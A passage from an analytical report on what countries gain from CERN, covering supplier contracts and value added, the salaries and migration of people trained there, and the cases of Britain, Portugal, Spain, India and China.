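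These ratios differ from CERN's official coefficients, which for 2020 to 2023 were 0.50 for the United Kingdom and 0.44 for Norway. Germany's must have been at least 0.53, because it was not among the 12 lowest countries. Streicher and Gabelberger include electricity, site services and outside-funded orders, which CERN leaves out. Most of the electricity and services come from the host states, so including them lowers every other country's share. Streicher and Gabelberger also classify orders by the supplier's nationality, while CERN uses the place where the goods were made.

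The result also depends on the period measured. Belgium's ratio is 0.85 over the 26 years, but its official coefficient for 2020 to 2023 was 0.42. Winning or missing a few large contracts can change a small country's figure substantially, and a four-year coefficient is a poor measure of how much experience its firms have built up.

### How much of the host states' share is local work?

Streicher and Gabelberger attribute the large French and Swiss shares to goods and services that are best bought nearby. Electricity, construction, repairs and security made up about 53% of French orders by value, with electricity alone accounting for a quarter. At a forum CERN held for civil engineering firms in 2023, 34 of the 48 companies that attended in person were French or Swiss (Lara, 2024, *Report on Procurement for 2023*).

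Most of this work probably adds little to advanced capability. France's nuclear plants would generate electricity the same way for any other large customer. Ordinary building and security contracts resemble the standard goods that had little effect on patents in the studies of suppliers. Some construction is more demanding. In 2025 CERN signed a contract for 28 vertical shafts to connect new underground galleries to the LHC tunnel, work few builders will have done before.

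Local work explains much less of Switzerland's share. The same categories made up only about a quarter of Swiss orders, and Swiss firms won 38% of CERN's spending on computers, electronics and optical products. For manufactured goods alone, Switzerland's share of orders is still about six times its share of contributions. France's ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5, and Italy's is almost exactly 1.

The Swiss lead in equipment has two plausible explanations. Swiss dealers may be reselling computers and instruments made in other countries, in which case Switzerland earns a sales margin but gains little skill. Or being close to CERN may help firms win development work, because their engineers can easily visit to discuss a prototype. In that case, the host states would be gaining the kind of contract that makes firms more capable.

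The product categories in the data are too broad to settle this. Streicher and Gabelberger note that their classification puts spacecraft and bicycles in the same group. An office laptop and a specialised detector chip would both count as electronics.

Bastianin and Del Bo (2020), in *Public procurement in Big Science*, looked at individual firms instead, using a database of those registered as possible suppliers for the LHC. They examined whether technology or politics better explained which firms received orders, and found that both a firm's technological features and the rules that aim to give each member a fair return affected its chances. They also found a premium for Swiss and French firms, even though CERN's rules favour countries with low returns and CERN has advised staff to avoid inviting host-state firms to smaller tenders where possible.

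This result also matters for the studies of patents and sales, because CERN may simply pick firms that were going to succeed anyway. If nationality helps decide who gets an order, the suppliers are not purely the technically best candidates, which makes this problem somewhat smaller but doesn't remove it.

### Suppliers' suppliers

The firm that signs a contract with CERN buys materials and parts from other firms, often abroad. To follow this money, Streicher and Gabelberger used an input-output model, which is built from tables of what each industry in each country buys from every other. In simplified form:

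value added = v × (f + Af + A²f + …)

Here f is CERN's orders by product and country, and A is the inputs each industry buys per franc of output. Af is therefore what the contractors buy, A²f is what their suppliers buy, and so on. Value added per franc of output, v, is the share of sales a firm has left for wages, depreciation and profit after paying for materials and services.

Of every CHF 100 that CERN spends, about CHF 38 becomes value added at the contractor and another CHF 56 at firms further up the supply chain. The model also includes about CHF 25 for producing replacements for machines that wear out in the process, which brings the total above CHF 100.

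Member states win 94% of CERN's contracts but receive 77% of the value added. Switzerland's share falls from 25.3% of contracts to 16.5% of value added, while Germany's rises from 7.0% to 9.3%, presumably because so many European firms buy German parts and machinery. Excluding the observers Japan and the United States, countries outside CERN win about 2% of contracts but receive about 13% of the value added. The 13% is slightly too high because the model has no separate data for two members, Israel and Serbia, and appears to count them with the rest of the world.

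China stands out among the non-members. It won only 0.2% of contracts, yet its share of value added rose from 0.5% in 1999 to about 5% by the end of the period. Streicher and Gabelberger argue that this spread of benefits is a reason to widen CERN's membership. It could equally be a reason not to join, since a country that makes widely used parts earns money from CERN without paying for membership.

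A country can gain value added from CERN's purchases without learning anything from them, and Streicher and Gabelberger state that their figures exclude any spillovers of knowledge or technology. A Chinese factory that makes standard circuit boards for a European electronics firm may never find out that one of them ended up at CERN. Its engineers do not meet CERN's engineers or revise a design with them. China's rising share reflects manufacturing strength it already had and is not evidence that CERN added to it.

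The model also assumes that a firm making special magnets for CERN buys its industry's average mix of inputs, which may be wrong for the most unusual orders. If a Swiss dealer sells CERN a server made in Asia, the model would apparently treat the server as Swiss-made and understate Asia's share. The model does not estimate what the firms would have sold without CERN's orders.

CERN depends on producers outside its membership for some advanced parts, whatever its purchasing rules. It is watching the political situation around the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC because the company is important to the detector upgrades. Members that pay for those detectors learn to design and use the chips, but the manufacturing skill stays in Taiwan.

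### What Britain got for its money

The United Kingdom is one of CERN's largest contributors but has had low returns for years. The most detailed account is *Evaluation of the Benefits that the UK has derived from CERN* (2020), which the consultancy Technopolis wrote for the Science and Technology Facilities Council, the agency that manages Britain's subscription. About 500 British firms sold to CERN between 2009 and 2018, with contracts worth £183.3 million in 2018 prices, or 5.9% of the total that CERN awarded.

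British firms won at least another £33.4 million through the experiments and CERN's pension fund. More than half of that went to firms such as actuaries and auditors for pension work unrelated to physics or engineering. But the official figures omit contracts that British universities and laboratories place themselves when they build parts of the experiments. Such contracts paid Micron Semiconductor, a British maker of silicon detectors, to develop new designs with university groups working on ATLAS, one of the LHC's large experiments. This kind of work may build more capacity than much of the work counted in the coefficient.

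Technopolis also estimated that supplying CERN brought British firms £1 billion in turnover over the decade, on top of the contracts. According to the evaluation's evidence document, Brown and colleagues asked suppliers what their turnover would have been if they had never worked for CERN, and the answers implied an average gain of 4%. The firms that replied had an average turnover of £7.8 million, so a 4% gain across 500 firms comes to about £157 million in 2018. Assuming that turnover had grown by 10% a year, they calculated a total of £1.05 billion for the ten years.

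The 4% figure is reasonably plausible, since it is well below the 14% that Rosemberg and colleagues found, but 65 replies are a weak basis for applying it to all 500 firms. Those 65 firms had won over £78 million from CERN across all years, or about £1.2 million each, while the average for all British suppliers was under £0.4 million in the decade. The periods differ, but the firms that replied were probably larger and more involved with CERN than most. A firm that once sold CERN a few thousand pounds' worth of standard parts is unlikely to have gained 4% in turnover.

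The £1 billion in turnover corresponds to about £110 million in profit, but Brown and colleagues got much lower estimates from two other methods. When they asked suppliers how much compensation they would want for losing the right to bid, the estimate was £22 million. When they applied the 1984 finding that each franc of orders leads to three francs of sales and savings, it was £33 million. Technopolis put the highest of the three estimates in its summary. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the extra sales may have been taken from other British firms, in which case the country as a whole gained less.

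Even £110 million over the decade is only about £11 million a year, while the United Kingdom spent an average of £152 million a year on CERN. Industrial contracts alone cannot justify that cost, so most of the return has to come from research and the people who train at CERN.

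## Where do people trained at CERN go, and do their home countries gain?

Most people who train through CERN remain employees or students of an institute in another country, so that country can initially use much of what they learn. Keeping their skills there is harder, because people with CERN experience tend to find good jobs, but many of those jobs are abroad. Studies of their salaries do not measure what their home countries gain.

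### Who moves to Geneva

CERN's staff and fellows move to the Geneva area, at least for a time. According to Gomes (2019), CERN's liaison for Portugal, staff posts last five years and early-career fellowships last up to three years. Britain has about 300 staff and 40 fellows at CERN, and British laboratories cannot use their skills until they return.

Summer students come to CERN for three months and technical students for a year. CERN also has its own doctoral programme, whose students can stay for up to three years but receive their degrees from their home universities. The programme averaged about 180 students a year in the 2010s, according to *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures* (Delugas, Giffoni and colleagues, 2025). Far more doctoral students come to CERN through its experiments. CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025* counts about 3,700 of them, mostly on the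 four large LHC experiments.

Users, who keep their jobs at home, are by far the largest group. Delugas and colleagues report that about half of them stay at CERN for weeks or months, and the rest stay longer, up to three years. Users also work on the same projects at their own institutes. *Study on the career trajectories of people with a working experience at CERN* (Bianchin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2019) found that experimental physicists generally did their research from home and only a small fraction spent extended periods at CERN.

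This arrangement helps a country keep what its researchers learn. A physicist who has spent the spring installing a detector in Geneva returns to a department with a workshop and doctoral students, and can show people there what went wrong. Much tacit knowledge spreads this way. The department can also keep the test equipment and software it developed for its part of the experiment, and use them to train people who have never been to CERN.

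But users do not always belong to an institute in their home country. In 2020, 93% of users from Italian institutes were Italian, but only 60% of those from British institutes were British and 28% of those from Swiss institutes were Swiss, according to CERN's *Users by Institute and Nationality* (2021). If a Greek physicist works for a British university, Britain benefits from her CERN experience for as long as she stays.

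### Careers after CERN

The broadest data on later careers come from CERN's alumni network. In October 2025, 26% of its members worked in research or education, 23% in computing, 5% in electronics, 4% in banking and finance, 4% in aerospace and 2% in government or international affairs, according to Rosemberg and colleagues. These figures cover only people who joined the network, including some who still work at CERN. People who lost touch with physics, or did badly after leaving, are probably less likely to have joined.

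In July 2025 CERN invited 10,394 members to take a survey, and 982 (9%) replied. Of these, 95% said that CERN had helped their careers, and 42% called its influence significant or fundamental. Because so few replied, the 95% mostly shows that the people who answered were happy with their time at CERN.

The survey also asked which skills people had used in other jobs. About 80% had made extensive use of what they learned about working in multicultural teams, and 52% had made extensive use of what they learned about innovating. Only 32% had made similar use of concepts from particle physics. Most of the benefit outside physics therefore seems to come from general skills. These are useful to almost any employer, but people can also learn them in many other places.

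Many people who left physics had not planned to. In the study by Bianchin and colleagues, 757 of the 2,692 respondents had left the field, and about six in ten of these worked in the private sector. CERN Courier's *Assessing CERN's impact on careers* (2019) reports that 70% of those who left did so mainly because the path to a permanent job was long and uncertain. That figure seems to combine the 43% who found the path too insecure with the 24% who had failed to get a permanent post. Respondents could choose several reasons, so some probably chose both, and the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 67%. Whatever the exact share, a shortage of permanent posts pushes many trained physicists into other work, and a country can benefit from that only if its own employers hire them.

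### What a stay at CERN does for salaries

The 2025 alumni survey asked people to compare their pay with that of peers who had a similar education but no CERN experience. The 437 who answered estimated that they earned 4% more on average, within a range of 2 to 6%. Few people know what their peers earn, so this is a guess. Rosemberg and colleagues also report figures for some groups, including a 13% advantage for people outside the European Union, but that figure is based on eight answers.

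Delugas and colleagues used people's reported salaries instead. They started from an equation that the economist Jacob Mincer developed in 1974 to explain earnings by years of schooling and years of work. It comes from human capital theory, which treats education and training as investments that make people more productive and therefore better paid. Delugas and colleagues added the time each person had spent at CERN. Their main version, in simplified form, is:

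ln(salary) = constant + 0.20 × ln(years of education) + 0.14 × ln(years of work) + 0.39 × ln(months at CERN) − 0.04 × [ln(months at CERN)]² + other factors

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the coefficients can be read as percentages. For example, someone with 10% more work experience earns about 1.4% more. The negative term at the end means that extra time at CERN adds less and less to earnings. The other factors include sex, sector, type of contract, field of work at CERN and country of employment. Country matters because Swiss salaries are high, and 23% of the sample worked in Switzerland.

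Between 2020 and 2022, CERN staff sent the survey to 2,600 people, and 710 replied. Delugas and colleagues removed people who were still at CERN, had spent more than eight years there, were over 40 or had left out important information such as their salary. That left 196 people, 86% of them men. On average, they had spent 3.4 years at CERN, had worked elsewhere for about four years since, and earned €77,401 a year.

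Delugas and colleagues conclude that an average-length stay at CERN raises a person's salary by 7%, or about €5,400 a year for the average person in the sample. Their estimates range from 2 to 10%. Some earlier estimates were higher. In 2016, Florio, Forte and Sirtori estimated 11.8%, mainly by asking students how much more they expected to earn than other people. Two-fifths of those students were still at CERN, so they had to guess both their own future salaries and other people's.

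The 7% comes from comparing longer stays at CERN with shorter ones, because everyone in the sample went there. If research groups kept their best people for longer, the figure would include the effect of ability that those people already had. Delugas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure a true salary premium without a control group, and suggest looking for one at the researchers' home institutes.

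The size of the effect is also uncertain. The coefficient of 0.39 has a standard error of 0.23, so on its own it is significant only at the 10% level. The 7% is hard to reconcile with the published coefficients, which imply that someone who stayed for the average 41 months earns about 19% more than a similar person who stayed for 12. Rounding could move the 19% by about five points either way, which would still leave it above 7%. A modest gain is plausible, but governments should not put much weight on the exact number.

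### Skill or prestige?

As with suppliers' sales, a rise in salary may come from learning or from CERN's reputation, and only learning clearly adds to national capacity.

Delugas and colleagues argue that skill matters more than prestige. In their survey, people who stayed longer generally reported improving more skills, including technical skills such as programming and data analysis and softer skills such as communication and leadership. Longer stays also went with higher pay, so Delugas and colleagues infer that the skills explain the pay. The link with length of stay is a fair argument against prestige being the only explanation, because a person can put CERN on a CV as easily after one year as after four. However, a long stay may also impress employers, since it can mean that CERN or a research group chose to keep someone.

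A more direct test gives their argument little support. Delugas and colleagues included both skills and length of stay in the salary equation. If skills explain why people who stayed longer earn more, then people who reported more skills should earn more, and the coefficient on length of stay should fall once skills are included. Instead, that coefficient rose from 0.39 to about 0.45. Soft skills made no measurable difference, and people who reported more technical skills earned slightly less than otherwise similar people.

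Delugas and colleagues say this is because skills and length of stay overlap too much for the equation to separate their effects. That may be part of the answer, but the overlap can't be very close, because the link between length of stay and the number of technical skills was not significant in two of the three models that counted those skills. The measure of skill may also be too crude, since people rated their own improvement on a five-point scale, and there is no reason to expect such ratings to predict salaries well.

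Delugas and colleagues had planned a better test, comparing employees with self-employed people, who have no employer to impress. They could not do it because only three of the 196 were self-employed.

They also ran the equation for 111 people over 40 and found no significant effect of time at CERN. They take this as support for a training effect, because training should matter most early in a career. But the older group's estimate of 0.25 is not clearly different from 0.39, given the uncertainty in both. The effect of prestige would probably also fade with age, since employers pay less attention to an old CV entry once they have seen someone's work.

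The study therefore leaves open how much of the gain comes from prestige. Rosemberg and colleagues repeat its conclusion that skill matters more, without these reservations. One of the study's four authors works at CERN, and the project studying CERN's proposed next collider funded it. People quite likely do learn at CERN, given the work they do there, but the salary data do not show that this learning matters more than reputation.

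### Do people go home?

The most encouraging figures on return come from Britain. Brown and colleagues cite a check on 86 students who had recently come back from long attachments at CERN. Of these, 96% were in work and 79% were working in the UK. More than half worked in universities, research institutes or schools, a third in the private sector, and 9% in the public sector, often in the health service.

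Most British-based students seem to use their training in Britain, at least at first. But the check covered people who had already returned, so it probably missed anyone who stayed in Geneva. It also recorded only their next job. And 86 is small compared with the roughly 1,000 people from the UK who took part in CERN's training schemes over ten years.

Bianchin and colleagues give figures for many more countries. For each country, the table shows how many respondents were nationals and how many lived there.

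| Country | Left particle physics: nationals | Left particle physics: residents | Still in the field: nationals | Still in the field: residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 22 | 95 | 37 | 428 |
| United Kingdom | 42 | 61 | 120 | 130 |
| Germany | 112 | 110 | 204 | 203 |
| Spain | 17 | 11 | 95 | 61 |
| Italy | 105 | 52 | 373 | 210 |
| Portugal | 20 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| Greece | 14 | 3 | 43 | 14 |

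At least 53 of the 105 Italians who had left particle physics were living abroad, even if every respondent living in Italy was Italian. By the same reasoning, at least 10 of the 20 Portuguese and 11 of the 14 Greeks who had left were also abroad. At least 73 foreigners who had left the field were living in Switzerland, and they were not there temporarily to work on CERN's experiments. Most of these Italians and Greeks were therefore living abroad, although it may be true overall that, as Bianchin and colleagues write, many people return to their home countries when they look for work outside research.

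CERN did not necessarily cause these moves. Among respondents who had left the field, 105 were Italian, but only 57 had an Italian doctorate. Some of the others had no doctorate, but many had probably emigrated before starting one. Measured by where people earned their doctorates, Italy's loss in this group is small, from 57 people to 52, although larger movements in both directions could produce the same totals. The data are also weak, because only 20 to 30% of the people contacted replied and the numbers for small countries are tiny.

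Other research suggests that many scientists who move abroad do not return. *Return migration of German-affiliated researchers* (2021) used publication records from 1996 to 2020 to follow researchers in all fields who had left Germany. About 34% of those who went to the United States came back, compared with 30% for the United Kingdom, 29% for France and only 20% for Switzerland. Publication records miss anyone who went home to a job in industry and stopped publishing, and some recent emigrants may still return, so the true rates are probably higher. Even so, a country that sends a scientist to a Swiss employer should not assume the move is temporary.

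These rates apply to people who changed employers, as CERN's staff and fellows do. Users have a position to go back to, so the user model is the safer way for a country to train people, but only while that position lasts. Most respondents who had left particle physics last worked in it as doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers on fixed-term contracts.

Joint research can also make emigration easier, because it introduces scientists to foreign colleagues who may later offer them jobs. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) describes the emigration of high-energy and nuclear physicists after the Soviet collapse as growing out of existing cooperation. In 2000, the worst year between 1998 and 2018, about 21 of every 1,000 published researchers in Russia, across all fields, left, and about 13 arrived. The paper also argues that continued collaboration softened the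 loss. Emigrants can invite former colleagues to visit and work with them on papers, but the country they left still has fewer people to run its own laboratories.

### Portugal's trainees

Portugal tried to make sure its engineers brought skills home from CERN. From 1996 its research funding agency, FCT, paid for young graduates to spend one or two years at CERN and other international laboratories. By 2019 the scheme had sent 181 people to CERN, according to Gomes, in fields such as electronics, cryogenics and robotics. CERN says it has such agreements with several member states, though its *Portuguese Trainee Programme* names only Portugal's.

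FCT was inconsistent about what it wanted from the traineeships. Its *Highlights of the Portuguese Traineeship Programme at CERN, ESA and ESO* (2015) states that trainees should return after two years and make Portuguese industry more competitive. In the same brochure, FCT's president counts careers abroad and staff jobs at the host laboratories as successes, and Portugal's delegate to CERN's council praises the "many" trainees who became staff there. If returning and staying abroad both count as success, the scheme can hardly fail. FCT sent a questionnaire to 71 trainees from 2010 to 2014, but only 38 answered, so it could not show where nearly half of them were.

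Some former trainees stayed at or near CERN, and at least one went elsewhere. Three former trainees featured in a CERN careers presentation all took positions in Switzerland, two as doctoral students and one as a CERN fellow. CERN was more likely to feature people who were still nearby, so these cases are weak evidence of where other trainees went. CERN's *2022 Follow-up Meeting* (2022) describes one former trainee who had joined CERN's staff and another who was doing a doctorate in Lisbon.

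Trainees who want to return need an employer that can use what they know. Antão (2023), the official who links Portuguese firms with CERN, notes in *CERN and Portuguese Industry* that Portugal has no large research facility of its own and that its industry has limited capacity to meet the more advanced needs of big laboratories. An engineer who has spent two years on superconducting magnets may find few jobs in Portugal that need this experience. Absorptive capacity therefore affects both whether trained people come back and how much a country learns from them.

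Portugal discontinued the scheme in 2019, but young people were still interested. In December 2022 Antão emailed the coordinators of more than 100 master's courses about openings at CERN and ITER, and Portuguese applications to CERN's technical student programme rose about tenfold the next year. He has since proposed industrial doctorates and traineeships shared between CERN and Portuguese companies. Both would link people to an employer in Portugal before they leave, which seems more likely to bring them back than stating in a brochure that they are expected to return.

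### Whose gain is it?

Suppose an engineer from Lisbon trains at CERN, takes a job in Zurich and earns €5,400 a year more than she would have without the training. The salary studies count the extra pay as a benefit of CERN. She gains from it, but Switzerland collects most of the tax and her Swiss employer benefits from her work. Portugal paid for her schooling and perhaps her traineeship, and may get little back unless she returns or works with people in Portugal.

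A Portuguese trainee who returns home from CERN may earn a higher salary without adding to national capacity. If an employer in Lisbon picks her over an equally good candidate because CERN is on her CV, she gains what the other candidate loses. If she would have learned the same skills in a Portuguese laboratory, the country gains nothing extra from having sent her to CERN.

The estimated benefit to Britain depends heavily on the assumed salary gain and on where people work. Brown and colleagues estimated that young researchers from the UK who had worked or trained at CERN earned an extra £489 million over a decade, assuming a 12% salary gain, and counted this as a benefit to the UK. With the 7% gain estimated by Delugas and colleagues, the total falls to about £285 million. If about a fifth of these people work abroad, as among the 86 students, and the estimate includes their salaries, then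 those working in Britain earned around £225 million of that total. This is roughly £23 million a year, compared with the £152 million a year that Britain spent on CERN. Some of it may still reflect prestige or skills that people would have gained anyway.

Salaries can also understate what a country gains. A physicist who returns from CERN to a modest university salary and spends 20 years teaching students to build detectors adds almost nothing to the wage figures, but gives the country people who can build them without CERN. By contrast, a physicist who leaves CERN for a London bank may earn a large premium without making any British laboratory more capable.

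## What changed in Spain, India and China when they joined CERN's work?

In the eight years after Spain returned to CERN in 1983, the number of experimental particle physicists in the country roughly tripled, while the number of theorists grew by little more than a third. A national research programme started at almost the same time, so membership alone cannot explain the difference. India and China have never been member states, but both have worked on the LHC and its experiments. They already had their own accelerator laboratories, which makes it harder to tell what CERN added.

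### Spain leaves and returns

Spain joined CERN in 1961 with hardly any particle physicists. *Particle physics is thriving in Spain* (Jarlskog, 2003) attributes this to the civil war and quotes the Spanish physicist Pedro Pascual, who found it hard to understand why the country had joined at all. *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023) describes experimental work as modest throughout Spain's first period of membership. At the Junta de Energía Nuclear (JEN), a state research centre in Madrid, a small group scanned photographs of particle tracks from CERN's bubble chambers. JEN began a two-year course for young physicists in 1965, and in 1966 it hired Antonio Lloret from France to build up an experimental group.

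Spain's government was already struggling to pay its contribution of about CHF 3 million a year. CERN's *Spain quits* lists reductions of 50%, 35% and 20% for 1964, 1965 and 1966. The finance committee then refused a further cut of 35%. In 1968 Spain asked to pay half its contribution for the next five years, and at the end of that year it left. According to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982), Spain said it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for a new accelerator. The government does not seem to have left because of any failure by its physicists, which makes the case more useful as a test.

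Lloret and two colleagues then left JEN, and some of the Spanish doctoral students at CERN stayed there or moved to other laboratories. The few who remained in Madrid kept analysing bubble chamber photographs with help from a group at CERN. Two physicists came back in 1971 and 1972, one from CERN and one from Brookhaven in the United States, and JEN gave the group more money. In 1973 a CERN committee approved an experiment the group had proposed, although Spain was no longer a member.

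Spain rejoined CERN in January 1983, and over the next six years its contribution rose from 30% to 83% of the normal amount. The table's counts for 1983 and 1991 come from *High-Energy Physics in Spain*, a review Bernabéu wrote in 1992. The totals for 2003 come from Jarlskog.

| Particle physicists in Spain | 1983 | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists | about 80 | about 110 | about 150 |
| Experimenters | about 40 | about 120 | about 270 |

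The theorists in the first two columns all had doctorates. The experimenters in 1991 include doctoral students, and those in 1983 probably do too, because the national programme counted students in its targets. Jarlskog does not say whether her totals include doctoral students.

### Membership or the national programme?

The number of theoretical physicists in Spain rose in an almost straight line from 1970, both while the country was outside CERN and after it rejoined. Theorists worked in the same universities as experimentalists and competed for the same kinds of posts, but they didn't need an accelerator. General growth in Spanish research should have expanded both fields at about the same rate, so it probably doesn't fully explain the faster growth in experimental physics.

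The cause must therefore be specific to experimental physics. The two candidates are Spain's renewed membership of CERN and a national plan, launched in 1984, that deliberately favoured experimenters. The plan aimed to raise their number from 40 to about 100 and the number of experimental groups from three to at least six, with only a moderate increase in theorists. It also paid for workshops and computing, and led to three new university chairs. Under the programme that followed in 1988, projects received about CHF 59,000 a year for each experimenter with a doctorate and CHF 5,400 for each theorist.

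Bernabéu writes that the return to CERN triggered the plan. If he is right, a government in Spain's position could expect both effects from joining, provided it was willing to pay for both. But Spain might instead have funded its physicists to work at CERN as non-members, as the United States does. The Madrid group had done this on a small scale in the 1970s. In 1981, before Spain had applied to return, the American physicist Samuel Ting invited the group to join L3, one of the four detectors planned for CERN's next accelerator, the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP).

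Spain's two periods of membership suggest that joining CERN was not enough on its own. The first lasted about seven years and produced little experimental work. Spain had almost no experimenters at the start and no national programme. The second time, it had a national programme and started with 40 experimenters, and the field tripled during the first eight years of membership. The comparison is rough, because much else had changed between the 1960s and the 1980s, including Spain's move from dictatorship to democracy and a general increase in support for research. In 1986 the government set up a national plan for all of science, modelled on the particle physics plan. Enrique Fernandez, a Spanish physicist quoted by Jarlskog, considers the wider plan the most important event in the history of Spanish science.

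Aguilar-Benitez, who helped write the particle physics plan, calls the result a "moderate" success and credits it mainly to national initiatives. He and Bernabéu both helped run the programme, so they had some reason to stress its importance. But neither had an obvious reason to play down CERN, where both had built their careers.

### What Spanish groups learned to build

Publication counts are a poor measure of how much Spanish experimenters learned. The experimenters published about 0.6 papers per person in 1986 and about two in 1990 and 1991, when LEP began to produce results. LEP papers carried hundreds of names, so the rise reflects the collider's success at least as much as any new skill in Spain.

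The equipment that Spanish groups built is better evidence of national capacity. The Valencia group took full responsibility for the time-of-flight detector in DELPHI, another LEP experiment, from the design and electronics to daily operation. The Madrid group, by then part of the research centre CIEMAT, designed and built a large set of tracking chambers for L3. Physicists at the Autonomous University of Madrid set up a clean room and wired tracking chambers there for ZEUS, an experiment at the German laboratory DESY. This last project comes closer than the others to showing national capacity, because it used a facility in Spain and did not involve CERN's accelerators.

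Spain caught up slowly. In 1991, it had about 90% of the European average number of theorists per capita but only 40% of the average number of experimenters. It was also slower to gain engineers than physicists. Jacob (1996) reports in *Physics and Industry and Industrial Participation in CERN* that CERN had 16 Spanish engineers in 1996, when a country of Spain's size could reasonably have expected 50, and that Spanish firms had won few contracts.

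Many of the trained people also lacked secure jobs. Jarlskog reported in 2003 that talented young physicists found it almost impossible to get permanent university posts, and that university engineers and technicians generally had only temporary ones. Twenty years later, Aguilar-Benitez said the shortage of posts for researchers was his biggest concern. Spain had trained hundreds of people by then but could easily lose them to other countries.

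### How India paid in parts

Indian physicists had worked on CERN experiments since the 1960s, but India took on a much larger role in 1996, when its Atomic Energy Commission decided to help build the LHC. India became an observer at CERN in 2002 and an associate member in 2017, according to CERN's *India*.

India contributed to the LHC in kind. A joint committee valued each item at what it would have cost in Europe. According to *Indian Participation in LHC and a Glimpse of the Road Ahead* (Sahni, 2008), CERN counted half of that value as India's contribution and credited the other half to an "Indian Fund". The fund paid for Indian scientists to stay at CERN and for other expenses in foreign currency. The government could therefore pay Indian workshops in rupees and have its scientists' stays at CERN funded in return. Since labour was cheaper in India, the equipment may have cost the government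 much less than the European price.

The first agreement set the value of the parts at CHF 34 million. India and CERN later raised this to CHF 60 million, according to *Indian Participation in LHC, SPL and CTF-3 Projects at CERN, Switzerland* by Bhanage, Dwivedi and colleagues. In 2008, Sahni put the contribution to the accelerator at about CHF 43 million, so India may have supplied less than the agreement allowed.

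The table lists the main components. RRCAT is the Raja Ramanna Centre for Advanced Technology, an accelerator and laser laboratory in Indore, and BARC is the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Mumbai. Both belong to India's Department of Atomic Energy. The information on manufacturers comes from Shrivastava's *Overview of India CERN Collaboration* (2017) and a paper by RRCAT's magnet team.

| Component | Number | Laboratory | Manufacturer |
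|---|---|---|---|
| Jacks that hold and align the main magnets | 7,080 | RRCAT | Avasarala; IGTR |
| Sextupole corrector magnets | 1,146 | RRCAT | Kirloskar Electric |
| Decapole and octupole corrector magnets | 616 | RRCAT | Crompton Greaves |
| Power supplies for magnet protection | 5,500 | BARC, RRCAT | Electronics Corporation of India |
| Units that detect magnet faults | 1,435 | BARC, RRCAT | Electronics Corporation of India |

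### From a laboratory to a motor factory

The corrector magnets are the clearest example of a new skill. These superconducting magnets, which weigh about five kilograms each, correct errors in the field of the LHC's main magnets. No Indian firm had made superconducting magnets before, according to Puntambekar, Bagre and colleagues in *Experiences with the Manufacturing, Testing and Quality Control*.

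RRCAT first developed the technology itself, working with CERN. Its staff wound coils from wire that CERN supplied, built prototypes and tested them at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. CERN then tested them at 1.9 degrees. Some steps went badly at first. For instance, the aluminium cylinder that compresses the coils kept getting stuck halfway when the team heated it and slid it on. RRCAT also developed an automatic winding machine and, with industry's help, an ultrasonic welder.

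Nobody in India had the right experience, so RRCAT then chose electric motor makers that could produce in large volumes. It gave one type of magnet to Kirloskar Electric and the other to Crompton Greaves, although this meant paying for two clean rooms and training two workforces. The firms had to learn to work to hundredths of a millimetre instead of tenths. RRCAT inspected every part of the first ten magnets. It also tested all the finished magnets at low temperature and rejected fewer than 0.5% of them. India delivered 86 fewer sextupole correctors than planned, but the European supplier of the other type was very late, and each side made up for the other's shortfall.

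Both RRCAT and the firms had learned to make something new. RRCAT probably kept more of that skill, because it had done the development and could use the skill in later accelerators, whereas a motor manufacturer has few other customers for superconducting magnets. When CERN wanted 516 extra octupole inserts, the manufacturer declined the work and RRCAT made them.

From about 2002, India also sent more than 90 qualified staff from four institutions to CERN, for one year each, to help test the LHC's main magnets (Chohan 2007, *LHC magnet tests*). The test teams had tested only 21 magnets in 2001 and 2002, but by February 2007 they had tested all 1,706. The Indian staff suggested many of the improvements to the testing. In 2003, for instance, the operators noticed that most magnets reached full field by the second attempt, and magnet experts then agreed to drop most of the further attempts.

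India itself set the one-year limit. Unlike many of Portugal's trainees, the engineers had somewhere to take their experience, because they were on leave from permanent jobs. Several of them most valued learning how to document and manage a large project. They did not learn to build the main magnets, which firms in Europe had made.

### What India made next

The LHC work led to further orders. RRCAT designed a 100-kilovolt power system for CERN's new linear accelerator, Linac4, and supplied five magnets and 62 vacuum chambers for a test facility. In return, India received four large radio-frequency amplifiers and other equipment for proton accelerators it was planning at home. Indian laboratories also began developing superconducting accelerating cavities with Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. *Magnet development programme at BARC* (Malhotra, 2020) lists 33 superconducting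 solenoids among BARC's magnets for Fermilab's new accelerator.

India's participation in the experiments also led to what Shrivastava calls the country's first large-scale production of a custom chip. The Saha Institute in Kolkata designed the chip to read out signals from ALICE, the LHC's heavy-ion experiment, and an Indian foundry made well over 100,000 copies.

It is harder to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. RRCAT was already an accelerator laboratory before it worked on the LHC, and it also developed its own synchrotron, Indus-2, which took about 400 staff more than ten years. BARC's solenoids and the LHC's corrector magnets came from different laboratories, so the earlier work on the magnets may have contributed little to the solenoids. Most of the people who describe the benefits, including Sahni and Shrivastava, took part in the collaboration.

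India's success with one part did not guarantee it the next order. RRCAT designed the LHC's jacks, but CERN designed the ones for the collider's upgrade and is having them made in Slovakia, according to Barriere and Duarte Ramos in *First batch of jacks for HL-LHC delivered at CERN*. That order is for only 140 jacks. Avasarala, one of the firms that made the Indian jacks, later won work on ITER.

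### China's plan for a collider of its own

Chinese groups work on all four large LHC experiments. The Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP) in Beijing leads China's contribution of superconducting corrector magnets to the LHC's high-luminosity upgrade, which will produce many more collisions. IHEP has also designed the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC), a ring 100 kilometres around that would produce Higgs bosons in large numbers and compete with CERN's next collider.

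Chinese physicists proposed the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC) in September 2012, shortly after experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had found the Higgs boson. The idea came directly from CERN's results, but CERN had published them, so physicists in any country could have responded in the same way.

The CEPC is linked more closely to CERN through people. Wang Yifang, who leads the project, worked on L3 as a student. Its international advisory committee includes Luciano Maiani, a former director-general of CERN (Biagini, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025). Many of the planned studies for the CEPC's detector also involve international research collaborations.

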